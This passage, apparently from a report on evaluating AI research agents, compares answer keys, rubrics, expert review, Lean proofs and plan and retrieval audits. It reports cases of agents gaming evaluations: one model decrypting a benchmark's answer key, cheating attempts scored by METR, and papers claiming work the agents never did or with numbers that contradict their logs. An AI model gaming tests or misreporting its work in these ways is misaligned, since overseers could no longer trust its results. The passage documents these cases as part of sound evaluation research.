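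In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) then trained graders to pick the best of many solutions to competition problems. A grader trained on human labels for individual steps picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers. In both studies, a person could mark a step right or wrong by looking at it. A step like "Don't follow up the second source on B" is harder to mark, because whether it is right depends on what else the agent knew.

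### How bad runs reach right answers

An agent can give the right answer without finding it through research, either by guessing or by recalling it from the model's training text. If the model recalls the answer, it would give the same one with the search tool switched off. This may not matter to a user who only wants the fact, but it makes the question useless for testing whether the agent can research.

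An agent with web access can also find the test's answers online. Scale AI's *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) found that agents tested on three popular question sets retrieved a copy of the question set with its answers for about 3% of questions. The copies were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%.

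Anthropic described a stranger case in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026). BrowseComp's answers are encrypted so that nobody finds them by accident. On two of the 1,266 questions, the model suspected that it was taking a test, identified the test, then found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. A grader who only compared the final answers with a key would have passed both runs, but the tool calls showed how the model had obtained the answers.

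The same confusion can arise outside benchmarks. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to a news report reposted on SoylentNews, the model had located existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, did not know about. The mistake was about where the solutions came from, so nobody needed to dispute the mathematics. Finding them in scattered literature was still useful.

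METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has had to decide how to score attempts in which a model cheated. Its *50% time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating. The figure is lower if those attempts count as failures and higher if they count as successes. METR does not consider the figures robust, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest. Someone had to examine the attempts to find the cheating, so even this outcome score depends on checking the process.

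### Comparing several runs

If an evaluator has no answer key but can run the agent again, they can ask it the same question several times and take the most common answer.

An evaluator can use disagreement between runs to calculate a minimum share of wrong answers without an answer key. If a question has one right answer and two runs differ, at least one of them is wrong, so the share of wrong answers is at least half the share of pairs that disagree. In the experiment by Zhai and colleagues, 62% of pairs disagreed, which means at least 31% of answers were wrong, and the actual share was 76%.

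Agreement is much weaker evidence. After the researchers' improvements, 62% of pairs agreed, but only 36% of answers were right. At most 36% of pairs could have agreed on a right answer, so at least 26% agreed on a wrong one.

This happens because runs of one agent are not independent. Suppose each run is wrong 30% of the time. Three runs would all be wrong only 2.7% of the time if their errors were independent, but 30% of the time if all the errors came from one misleading page at the top of the search results. On the smoking question, every run might take the 13% figure from the same snippet. Using agents built on different models removes some shared errors, but those agents may still read the same page.

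### Grading a report with a rubric

Many research questions call for a report of several pages, which can't be checked against an answer key. Evaluators grade these reports with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good report should meet. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,593 criteria for 101 questions, with 20 to 43 per question. One person drafted each question and its criteria, a second sent them back for revision until satisfied, and a third made the final changes.

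Each criterion has a weight. For a report on whether social media has done more harm than good, covering at least five areas of society earns 5 points, mentioning a law or policy earns 3, and making blanket statements about mental health without citations loses 4. If a report covers the five areas, mentions no policy and makes some uncited blanket statements, a judge who may award partial marks can apply half the penalty and give 5 + 0 − 2 = 3, while a judge who must choose between yes and no, and decides that the fault isn't bad enough to count, gives 5. Even the best commercial agents met less than 68% of the criteria on average, mainly because they missed unstated requirements and reasoned poorly about what they had found.

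Writing a rubric takes much more work than applying one. The project took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per question. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) spreads some of this work across tasks by applying the same 101 criteria to all 50 of its report-writing tasks. Because a model judge can miss errors that a specialist would notice, experts also wrote guidance for each task on what an adequate report had to contain.

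A rubric can catch faults that an answer key misses. If the smoking report listed falls for only four of the five countries, it would lose the points for comparing all five. But the agent could earn those points by adding "E's fall was smaller", even if it had never looked E up.

The scores in *DEER* suggest that this is a weakness, because a reader who sees only the finished text could easily prefer a report written without research. Han and colleagues graded the same models with and without research tools. For analytical soundness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.81 without searching and 5.37 as a research agent, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5.48 and 5.22. The benefit of research appeared only when the evaluators checked claims against outside sources. Gemini's score for information integrity rose from 2.23 to 6.01 with research, and Claude's rose from 2.27 to 6.04.

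*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics for unsolved scientific problems. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to existing papers, mostly their own, and stated what each follow-up had to achieve to succeed. Nine agents attempted each one and submitted a paper with its code and logs. None of the 135 submissions met every condition.

The results on a separate list of integrity criteria were more revealing. One criterion, for instance, was that every number in the paper must trace back to a log. On this list, 114 submissions failed, most often because the paper claimed work that the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted the logs. The best agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, passed on 11 of its 15 submissions, and six of the nine agents never passed. The grading is strict, since a submission fails if it misses a single criterion. The judge was also GPT-6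 Astra, so the top score deserves some caution. But the judge could find these contradictions only because it had the logs and code to compare with the paper. Grading took about 63 hours, while producing the submissions took 1,943.

### Asking an expert

An expert can judge work that has no answer key or rubric. Kirgis and colleagues gave the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, computing power for experiments and full access to the web. Because the papers were unpublished, it could neither recall the findings nor look them up. To get the best-qualified experts they could, Kirgis and colleagues had the researchers who wrote the papers grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

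The agent handled all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments unprincipled and the conclusions unsupported by the evidence. So an expert can detect unsound research from the finished paper, at least when the weakness is visible there. Only the logs showed that in both runs the agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of its model credit unspent. They also showed that when automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agent mostly added caveats and carried on.

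The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample, though repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness gave similar results. The larger problem is that this method takes days of work from people who have spent months on the same question, and most reports won't have such people to check them.

Ordinary peer review is easier to arrange but much less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. Reviewers also don't have to verify every line.

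Developers can exploit this noise by submitting many papers, since generating another costs little. If a weak system's papers each had a 25% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted ten would have a 94% chance of at least one acceptance to announce. An acceptance means little unless the developer also discloses the rejections. The AI Scientist-v2, which describes a program that automates machine-learning research, reports all three of the program's workshop submissions, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold.

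### Formal proof

In mathematics, checking the finished proof can settle whether a theorem is true. *Lean* is a programming language for writing a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. The checking program accepts the proof only if each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Nobody needs to know whether the run was sound, or even whether the proof was guessed or copied, because the proof contains its whole justification.

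OpenAI's recent releases show how important such a proof is. In August 2026 the company published ten results from an internal model, each with a formal proof that a machine can recheck (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a far larger release. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, and only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

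Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than 24 hours later. One of them had a wrong plus or minus sign, which invalidated an argument there and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae credits outside experts with noticing the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

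Mathematicians still rely on expert review for the results without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 of the number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant, and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, though he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. A model can now write proofs faster than specialists can read them. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, which seems sensible.

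The unverified results also have a selection problem. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Suppose, for illustration, that the model failed on 3,600 of them but wrote a convincing false proof for 2% of those failures. The apparent successes would then include 72 false results. The number of failed attempts doesn't matter for a theorem with a Lean proof.

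A complete Lean proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the claim in the manuscript. For example, a theorem about every country with a negative smoking rate is true but worthless, because there are no such countries. Someone also has to read Lean's list of the axioms the proof uses, because the author may have added one that assumes the difficult part. The check does not establish that a result is new or important, and it would have accepted correct formal versions of the old Erdős solutions.

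Claims about how a model found a proof need evidence beyond the proof itself. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every October paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating this as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. The origin of OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is also disputed. Two mathematicians allege that the company accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Checking the proof won't settle this dispute, which Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats as a question of whether researchers can trust AI companies with unpublished work.

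Most research questions have no formal proof. For the smoking question, Lean could verify that B had the largest fall, assuming the ten smoking rates were correct, but it could not verify the rates themselves. Writing out the theorem would still have helped a little, because the agent would have found that it had no figures for E.

### The same papers with and without their logs

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how much an auditor misses by looking only at the finished work. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from an idea to a written paper. The systems had to train programs to classify strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. The researchers invented this task so that it could not have been in any model's training data. They looked for four faults.

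**Choosing convenient tests.** Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets to test its method on. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels until the researchers showed it the best known score on each dataset. The share of easy datasets among its choices then rose from 18.0% to 47.1%.

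**Leaking test data into training.** The researchers secretly made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so a method that had not trained on them could score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system leaked test data into training. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs, and its code showed that it sometimes used a smaller sample or made-up data. Its papers did not always disclose this.

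**Misusing measures of success.** The systems could report two equally valid measures, one of which made the results look better. Neither system consistently chose that one. When the task description listed one particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes ignored both and used a measure of its own.

**Choosing an experiment after seeing the test results.** The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both choose which of several experiments to develop or report. The researchers swapped the test scores of five experiments so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory chose it 1% of the time before and 10% afterwards. Choosing by test score inflates the reported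 result, because some experiments score well by luck.

Luo and colleagues then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The model judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code. In the table, hits are the faulty projects it flagged, and false alarms are the clean projects it flagged.

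| Fault | Accuracy: paper alone → with logs and code | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient tests | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Leaked data | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Winner picked afterwards | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% → 74.0% | 47.0% → 78.3% | 44.3% → 30.0% |

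When the model saw only the paper, it did about as well as random guessing. It flagged 47.0% of the faulty projects and 44.3% of the clean ones.

The improvement with logs and code is large, but part of it may come from how the researchers built the test. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by hand. For leaked data, they changed the code to mix test data into the training set and altered the logs to match. This put the evidence in the logs and code that the better-informed detector checks, and accuracy rose most for leaked data. Faults that arise naturally may leave less obvious evidence.

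The false alarms would also matter more in ordinary use, where probably fewer than half of all projects have a given fault. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 projects have it. At the overall rates, the detector with logs and code would flag 78 of those and 270 clean ones, so only 22% of its flags would be correct. With the paper alone, about 11% would be correct, compared with 10% if projects were picked at random. An auditor with the logs could use such a detector to decide which projects to read first, but would still have to read them before accusing anybody.

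## Checking the plan

An auditor who has the record can start with the plan, because a gap there, such as the missing country E, affects everything that follows. To check the plan, the auditor needs only the question and the actions the agent decided to take, not an answer key or the sources.

The plan includes every action the agent chose during the run, since agents revise their plans as they read. An agent that leaves out E at step 1 but searches for it at step 5 has covered E.

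### Matching actions to requirements

The auditor splits the question into separate requirements and the plan into single actions, then notes which requirements each action serves. The smoking question has six requirements: the falls in A, B, C, D and E, and a comparison of the five. The table adds an action the agent did not take, a search for cigarette taxes in A, to show both kinds of fault.

| Planned action | Requirement it serves |
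|---|---|
| Look up smoking rates in A | A's fall |
| Look up smoking rates in B | B's fall |
| Look up smoking rates in C | C's fall |
| Look up smoking rates in D | D's fall |
| Look up cigarette taxes in A (added) | None |
| Compare the falls | Comparison |
| No action | E's fall |

The agent never planned for E, and the tax search would not have helped to answer the question. (It might have if the question had been why smoking fell.)

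The result depends on how the auditor splits the question. If the requirements were "adult smoking", "from 2010 to 2020", "countries A to E" and "largest fall", looking up A would seem to meet the third, and the check would not reveal that E was missing. Each requirement has to be small enough that an agent can miss it without missing the others.

The check also can't show how well the agent carried out its plan. The step "Look up smoking rates in B" passes even though the agent never opened B's page.

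### How DeepHalluBench scores a plan

Zhan and colleagues automated this check in DeepHalluBench, a benchmark for the errors that research agents make during a run. They call their classification of errors PING (an earlier version of the paper called it PIES), after its four types:

- **Propagation:** the agent plans an action that builds on an earlier false claim.
- **Intent:** the plan strays from the question or leaves part of it out.
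- **Noise-induced:** the agent retrieves useful evidence but doesn't use it.
- **Grounding:** the agent makes a claim that its sources don't support.

The plan check looks for errors of intent. A language model splits the question into requirements and the agent's plans into actions, then rechecks both lists to correct bad splits. A program scores how relevant each action is to each requirement, sorts the scores, and looks for a sharp drop. Requirements above the drop count as served. For example, "look up smoking rates in A" might score 0.9 for A's fall and about 0.3 for everything else, so it would serve only that requirement. Any requirement that no action serves counts as neglected.

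To find stray actions, a model judge reads each action together with the question, the earlier actions and the relevant earlier findings. The judge has to assume that earlier actions still in progress will succeed, so it doesn't penalise an agent for planning a comparison before the data arrive. It marks an action as deviating only if it's completely irrelevant. Its instructions give the example of researching medieval banking regulations to answer a question about the 2008 financial crisis.

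The score for failures of intent adds two fractions:

H_I = deviating actions / all actions + neglected requirements / all requirements

For the table above, this gives 1/6 + 1/6 = 0.33. Without the added tax search, it gives 0/5 + 1/6 = 0.17.

The sum is hard to interpret. It can reach 2, and a longer plan makes the first fraction smaller. With ten more sensible searches, the tax search would contribute 1/16 instead of 1/6. The second fraction weights every requirement equally, although leaving out E undermines the whole answer and leaving out a preferred unit of measurement might not matter. Zhan and colleagues report the two fractions separately, which is more useful than adding them, but for a single run it is even more useful to name the neglected requirement.

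### What the agents left out

DeepHalluBench contains 100 questions that Zhan and colleagues chose because they provoke errors. They began with 322 questions from three existing collections and ran two open-source agents on all of them. From each collection, they kept the 25 questions on which the two agents had the worst average scores across the four types of error.

The researchers created the other 25 questions by changing a detail in answerable questions so that they no longer had answers. One original question described a town where a mason had carved the badge of a ship that sank on Easter Sunday, and the researchers changed the day to Halloween. They spent about half an hour on each altered question confirming that it had no answer. An agent should report that there is no answer, but one that ignores the altered detail can still find the original answer and report it with confidence.

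Six agents attempted the 100 questions, half of which called for a report and half for a short answer. Grok has no plan scores because its web page doesn't show its planning. The other five scored as follows.

| Agent | Neglected requirements | Deviating actions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Qwen | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| Perplexity | 18.4% | 3.1% |
| Gemini | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| Salesforce (open source) | 28.5% | 2.2% |

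For four of the five agents, neglected requirements were a much bigger problem than deviating actions. OpenAI's agent neglected the fewest requirements but had the highest share of deviating actions, while Gemini had the lowest share but neglected more than four times as many requirements as OpenAI's agent. With five agents this could be chance, but an agent that tries more directions might both cover more of the question and deviate more often. Actions based on earlier false claims were even rarer than deviating actions, at 0.2% to 1.8%.

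The Salesforce agent shows why an auditor might want plan scores as well as an outcome check. It had the highest accuracy on the 50 short-answer questions, 40%, but it got all of its correct answers by declining to answer unanswerable questions and solved none of the 25 answerable ones. Its plans scored lowest for coverage, which an evaluator who saw only the overall accuracy would miss.

These figures come from a stress test and don't represent everyday rates. The researchers selected most of the questions using a score that includes plan errors, which partly explains the high rates of neglect. However, the scoring is lenient. Almost no action with some connection to the question is labeled "deviating", and a requirement counts as served if an action looks relevant to it, even if the search was hopeless. A rate below 4% therefore doesn't show that the agents planned efficiently.

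### Scoring the whole process

Another approach is to grade the quality of the whole run. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, combine the final answer, the efficiency of the search and the quality of the reasoning in one score:

U = correct × √(E × C)

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. E measures efficiency, mainly by comparing the cost of the agent's actions with a small bonus for longer tasks. C is the average of two scores, one for how well the cited evidence supports the claims and one for how quickly the agent recovers from misleading information the researchers planted. An agent that recovers in two steps scores 0.82 on the second, and one that takes ten steps scores 0.37.

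Multiplying E and C stops a strong score from hiding a weak one. An agent with E = 0.9 and C = 0.1 gets √0.09 = 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

On 500 tasks, the agents ranked differently by utility U than by success rate. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest success rate of the open-source agents, 65.8%, but its utility was 0.65. AgentFounder-30B had a utility of 0.81 with a success rate of 60.1%.

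Those utilities don't fit the formula if they are averages over all tasks. An agent that scores 0 on 39.9% of tasks would have to score well above 1 on the rest to average 0.81, but the published values of E and C are all below 1. Multiplying each success rate by √(E × C) gives roughly 0.54 for AgentFounder and 0.50 for DeepSeek, which would still put AgentFounder ahead, but by much less.

*TRACE* is also of limited use to an auditor who doesn't know the answer, because it judges a step's progress by how similar the retrieved text is to the right answer. If two steps in a row make no progress, the second can be penalized further. In the smoking run, the right answer is B, so once the agent had found B's figures, pages about C and D would probably count as no progress. The agent could then lose points for looking up D, even though it has to check D to know that B had the largest fall.

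*MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark from the agent developer MiroMind, grades the research process without needing a known right answer. A model judge scores the breadth and depth of the research, whether the agent refined its conclusions, how critically it treated sources, and how much effort it wasted. The judge also checks whether the main findings in the record appear in the report, whether those in the report appear in the record, and how the agent handled contradictions.

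On 70 text-only tasks, all 13 systems scored higher for breadth than for depth. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest breadth score, 79.1, but scored only 58.8 for depth. A larger problem was tracing the report's conclusions back to the record. Scores for this ranged from only 36.8 to 63.3, compared with 59.6 to 87.0 for carrying findings from the record into the report. Some of the untraceable material may be invented, and some may come from reasoning that the provider doesn't show.

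*MiroEval* found a correlation of 0.88 between process quality and outcomes across 13 systems, and calls process quality a reliable predictor of outcomes. Because the correlation compares systems rather than runs, it is weak evidence about any one run. OpenAI models scored both the processes and the reports, so the same preferences may have influenced both sets of scores and strengthened the correlation. MiroMind's own agent came first, with a process score of 74.7 against 73.1 for OpenAI's.

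The scores are better for comparing agents than for passing or failing a run. When MiroMind replaced the judge with a Gemini model, overall scores rose by 13 to 17 points but the ranking stayed the same, so the meaning of a score of 65 depends on the judge. An average can also hide a serious gap. The smoking run might get respectable marks for looking up four countries and finding a second source on B, and the final score would not reveal the gap on E.

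### Writing conditions for each step

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to check a *workflow*, a written set of steps for an agent to follow. Each step has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which should hold when it ends.

For the smoking question, the step "compare the falls" would have the precondition that the agent has the 2010 and 2020 rates for all five countries. The step that looks up country A would have the postcondition that the agent has both of A's rates. Before the agent runs, Lean checks whether the postconditions of earlier steps guarantee each step's precondition. Here the check fails because no step provides country E's rates.

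This check assumes the model does each step correctly, so it tests whether the steps fit together. After a run, a second check uses the record to test which postconditions held. Lean or ordinary programs test precise postconditions, and a model judge tests those stated only in plain language. In one coding task, the second check found a step that had marked a repair as verified while some software tests were still failing.

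Wang and colleagues had a model write 40 workflows, then compared some that passed the pre-run check with some that failed it. Five models used three workflows from each group on each kind of task.

| Task | Success with passing workflows | Success with failing workflows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hard programming problems | 58.3% | 43.5% |
| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.6% | 27.5% |

The advantage held for every model on both tasks. However, each group had only three workflows per task, so one unusually good or bad workflow could account for much of the difference. The workflows that failed the check still solved more than 40% of the programming problems, and Wang and colleagues note that a failed check doesn't rule out a right answer.

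Someone reading one step at a time could easily miss some of the faults. For the questions about papers, 21 of the 40 workflows failed the full check, but only 8 failed when the researchers removed the conditions that apply across several steps. In one workflow, the agent could see its earlier judgements as it assessed each multiple-choice option, so its opinion of option A could influence its opinion of option B.

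A language model writes the conditions, which is another possible source of error. People checked 1,460 of them and found 36 that were wrong, about 2.5%. Correcting these didn't change whether any workflow passed.

The method suits tasks whose workflow someone can write in advance, but research agents usually plan as they go. A workflow can also be consistent without answering the question. If its author had written "compare the falls in A, B, C and D", every precondition would hold and the workflow would pass. To catch the missing country, someone has to take the final condition from the question itself.

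### When there is no single correct path

The main objection to checking plans is that open research has no single correct path, so a check can penalize a good but unusual approach. The risk is greatest when an evaluator compares a run with a reference solution. *TRACE* does this in one of its tests, which measures how much of the reference solution an agent has to see before it succeeds 90% of the time. An agent gets no credit in this test for having a better idea than the reference solution.

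The usual solution is to check whether the plan covers the question, without comparing it to a reference path. DeepHalluBench takes its requirements from the question alone, and *MiroEval* does not assume that research must take a particular form. An agent that used a single international table instead of five national sources would pass, because that one step meets the requirements for all five countries.

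This works well for finding neglected requirements but less well for finding stray actions. A judge often can't tell whether an odd search is a waste of time until the agent has read the results. A search about medieval banking rules, for example, might help explain the 2008 financial crisis. DeepHalluBench's lenient rule avoids penalizing unusual approaches but also misses a lot of wasted effort. That seems the right choice for judging soundness, because an unnecessary search costs money but doesn't usually weaken the conclusion, while leaving out a country can weaken it.

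Coverage is harder to judge when the right plan becomes clear only after reading. Suppose C's statistics page has a note that the survey changed its definition of a smoker in 2015. A sound comparison now needs figures that use a consistent definition, but an agent that ignored the note could still meet every requirement taken from the question. The same problem arises at step 6 of the smoking run, when the agent reads the second source on B and has a new task, to find out whether the rate in 2020 was 13% or 15%.

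An auditor can add such requirements while reading the record and note the step at which each one arose. The agent then doesn't lose marks at step 1 for something it could only have learned at step 6. But the auditor needs some knowledge of the subject to recognise what the new evidence requires. An auditor who knows how the run ended can also easily overestimate how obvious the next move was.

New evidence can also make a requirement unnecessary. Suppose the agent had learned that only 5% of adults in E smoked in 2010. E's rate could not then have fallen by more than 5 percentage points. D's fell by 8, so the agent could have skipped E's 2020 figure without weakening its answer. A simple coverage check would still report the missing figure as a neglected requirement. Before treating a gap as a fault, the auditor should look in the record for a reason. The record of the smoking run contains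 no reason for leaving out E.

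## Checking what was searched, found and used

An agent's search can fail even when its plan covers every part of the question. An auditor can ask four questions to judge the retrieval.

| Question | What the auditor compares | In the smoking run |
|---|---|---|
| Did the queries fit the need? | Queries with requirements | No query for E |
| Did the search return the relevant documents? | Results with the documents that exist | Both sources on B came up; unknown for the rest |
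| Did the agent open them? | Cited pages with fetched pages | It never opened B's page |
| Did it use what it read? | Retrieved text with the answer | It ignored the 15% for B |

Whether the search returned the relevant documents is the hardest to check, because the record can't show what a search failed to find.

### Whether the queries fit the need

An auditor compares each query with the requirement it was meant to serve. The question is about the share of adults who smoke, but the query "Cigarette sales in B 2020" would return the number of cigarettes sold. Zhan and colleagues count a query as a planning error if it strays from the question or misinterprets it. Near misses like the sales query are easy to overlook because they return plausible pages about something else.

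Good queries make a large difference. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. Given each whole question as a single query, the best search program returned 47.7% of the relevant documents in its first 100 results. GPT-5 used the same program but wrote about 22 queries per question and saw five results for each. It found 79.0% of the relevant documents while seeing at most about 109 documents per question, because it could search for them piece by piece and base later queries on earlier results.

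Building on earlier results also has a drawback. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that early findings influence which queries an agent writes next, which pages it opens and when it stops. An agent that first finds a page praising B's anti-smoking campaign may spend the rest of the run investigating why the campaign worked. The auditor should therefore look for at least one query that could have turned up evidence against the answer.

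### Recall in a fixed collection

*Recall* is the fraction of all relevant documents that a search found. Measuring it requires knowing how many relevant documents exist.

For *BrowseComp-Plus*, OpenAI's o3 model received each question with its answer and looked for web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking whether the pages together proved the answer and searching for more where they didn't. The 830 remaining questions have an average of 6.1 relevant documents each, mixed in with documents on similar subjects.

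In 2025, GPT-4.1 had a recall of 16.4% with a simple keyword search. GPT-5 reached 61.7% with keyword search and 79.0% with a better search program, so an auditor who sees sensible queries and poor results shouldn't blame the agent. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) raised recall to 94.5% in *CORE*, using GPT-5.4 and a harness that searches long passages but shows the agent only the best-matching snippet from each.

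They also tested the same setup on much larger collections.

| Collection | Recall | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 web documents | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| 6 million Wikipedia articles | 57.9% | 51.3% |
| 553 million web documents | 20.4% | 68.4% |

In the last row, the agent missed four fifths of the relevant documents and still answered most questions correctly. Vuong and colleagues explain that many documents in the largest collection state the same facts. That collection has only 57 questions, but each has about 117 relevant documents, compared with fewer than two in the Wikipedia set, and nobody needs to read all 117 to answer. For an auditor, counting the required facts the agent found is more useful than counting the documents.

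Other benchmarks take their relevant documents from the reference lists of published papers. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) turns the titles and abstracts of 63 papers into research questions, and the agent has to find the papers each one cited. The collection it searches contains all of them, so if one is missing from the agent's citations, either the search missed it or the agent chose not to cite it. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best agent found 20.9% of the papers experts had cited. Newer agents reached at most 25.1%, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their *precision*, the share of listed papers that belonged there. Matching experts' citations is a harsh standard, since two experts writing on the same subject would not cite the same papers either.

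A model can also reproduce a reference list from its training text without finding the papers through a search. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) measures this by giving the model a paper's title and abstract but no tools, and asking it to name up to 30 earlier papers. In an audit, a cited source that appears in none of the search results is a sign that the model drew it from its training text.

### Why the live web allows no such count

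Nobody has a list of all the relevant pages on the open web. Commercial search engines don't reveal how they choose their results, so when a page is missing, it can be unclear whether the query was bad or the engine never indexed the page.

Even a frozen collection becomes hard to score once it includes many documents that nobody has checked. When Chen, Ma and colleagues added about 9.7 million unexamined documents to theirs, the share of known relevant documents in the top 100 fell from 47.7% to 37.6%. Some of the added documents that displaced them may have been useful, but the scoring treats unjudged documents as irrelevant.

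Auditors can instead measure *relative recall*, the share of items already known to be relevant that a search returns. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* tested three standard search filters on 1,456 clinical trials that were included in earlier reviews and listed in the medical database MEDLINE. The filters retrieved 98%, 94% and 91% of the trials. For the smoking question, an auditor could list the five national statistics offices and one or two international databases, then look for each in the stored search results. This takes minutes and would expose the gap on E, but it can't reveal a good source the auditor doesn't know about.

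High average recall also doesn't guarantee high recall in a single run. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* found that a combination of three databases had 96% recall across many reviews taken together, but a 30% chance of missing more than 5% of the references for any single review.

### Estimating what was missed from the overlap

When an agent has several sub-agents, their records allow a rough estimate of how many relevant sources they all missed. Suppose one sub-agent found 40 relevant sources and another found 30, with 20 in common. Together they found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different sources.

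The first sub-agent found 20 of the second one's 30 sources, or two thirds. If it found the same share of everything relevant, then its 40 sources are two thirds of the total, and the total is 60:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each found, and m is the number both found, so about 10 sources were missed. This method, called *capture-recapture*, comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate the size of animal populations, according to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*.

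*Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a version with a small correction, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, which gives an estimated total of 59.5 sources here. The usual margin of error puts the total between about 50 and 70, so the sub-agents may have missed anywhere from 0 to 20 sources.

The calculation assumes that the two searches were independent, which is doubtful for two copies of one model using one search engine. Suppose there are 100 relevant sources, 60 in English and 40 in other languages, and both sub-agents search only in English. They can still find 40 and 30 sources with 20 in common, which gives the same estimate of 60 and suggests they missed 10 sources when they missed 50. Similarly worded searches also make the estimate too low, because both sub-agents find the pages that are easy to find and miss the hard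 ones. If they had 28 sources in common instead of 20, the estimate would be 43, only one more than the 42 they found between them.

The estimate can also be far too high. A lead agent often gives each sub-agent a different part of the subject, so they share few sources regardless of how many they missed. If they share two sources, the formula gives 600. Before using the formula, an auditor should check that both sub-agents had the same task. The auditor also has to recognise when two addresses or slightly different titles refer to the same source. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, which uses capture-recapture to estimate completeness, matched references approximately because small typographical differences would often have prevented an exact match.

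Systematic reviewers, who try to find every study on a medical question, have used the method with more complex statistical models, but the results depend a good deal on the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a comparison by Rücker and colleagues in which two models gave estimates of 82 and 127 missed articles for one review, and 140 and 188 for another review. An auditor can treat a large estimate as a reason to look further, but a small one is weak evidence that the search was complete.

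Reviewers also look for the missing studies directly. In *Modular literature review*, 29 extra searches produced 25 records, but only four were relevant studies that the review would otherwise have missed. Checking reference lists takes even less work. In *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy*, a search of two databases missed 46 of 302 studies, but 24 of the 46 appeared in the reference lists of other studies in the same reviews. An auditor with stored pages can check, without running any searches, whether several of the pages cite a source that the agent never opened.

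### Whether the agent opened the pages

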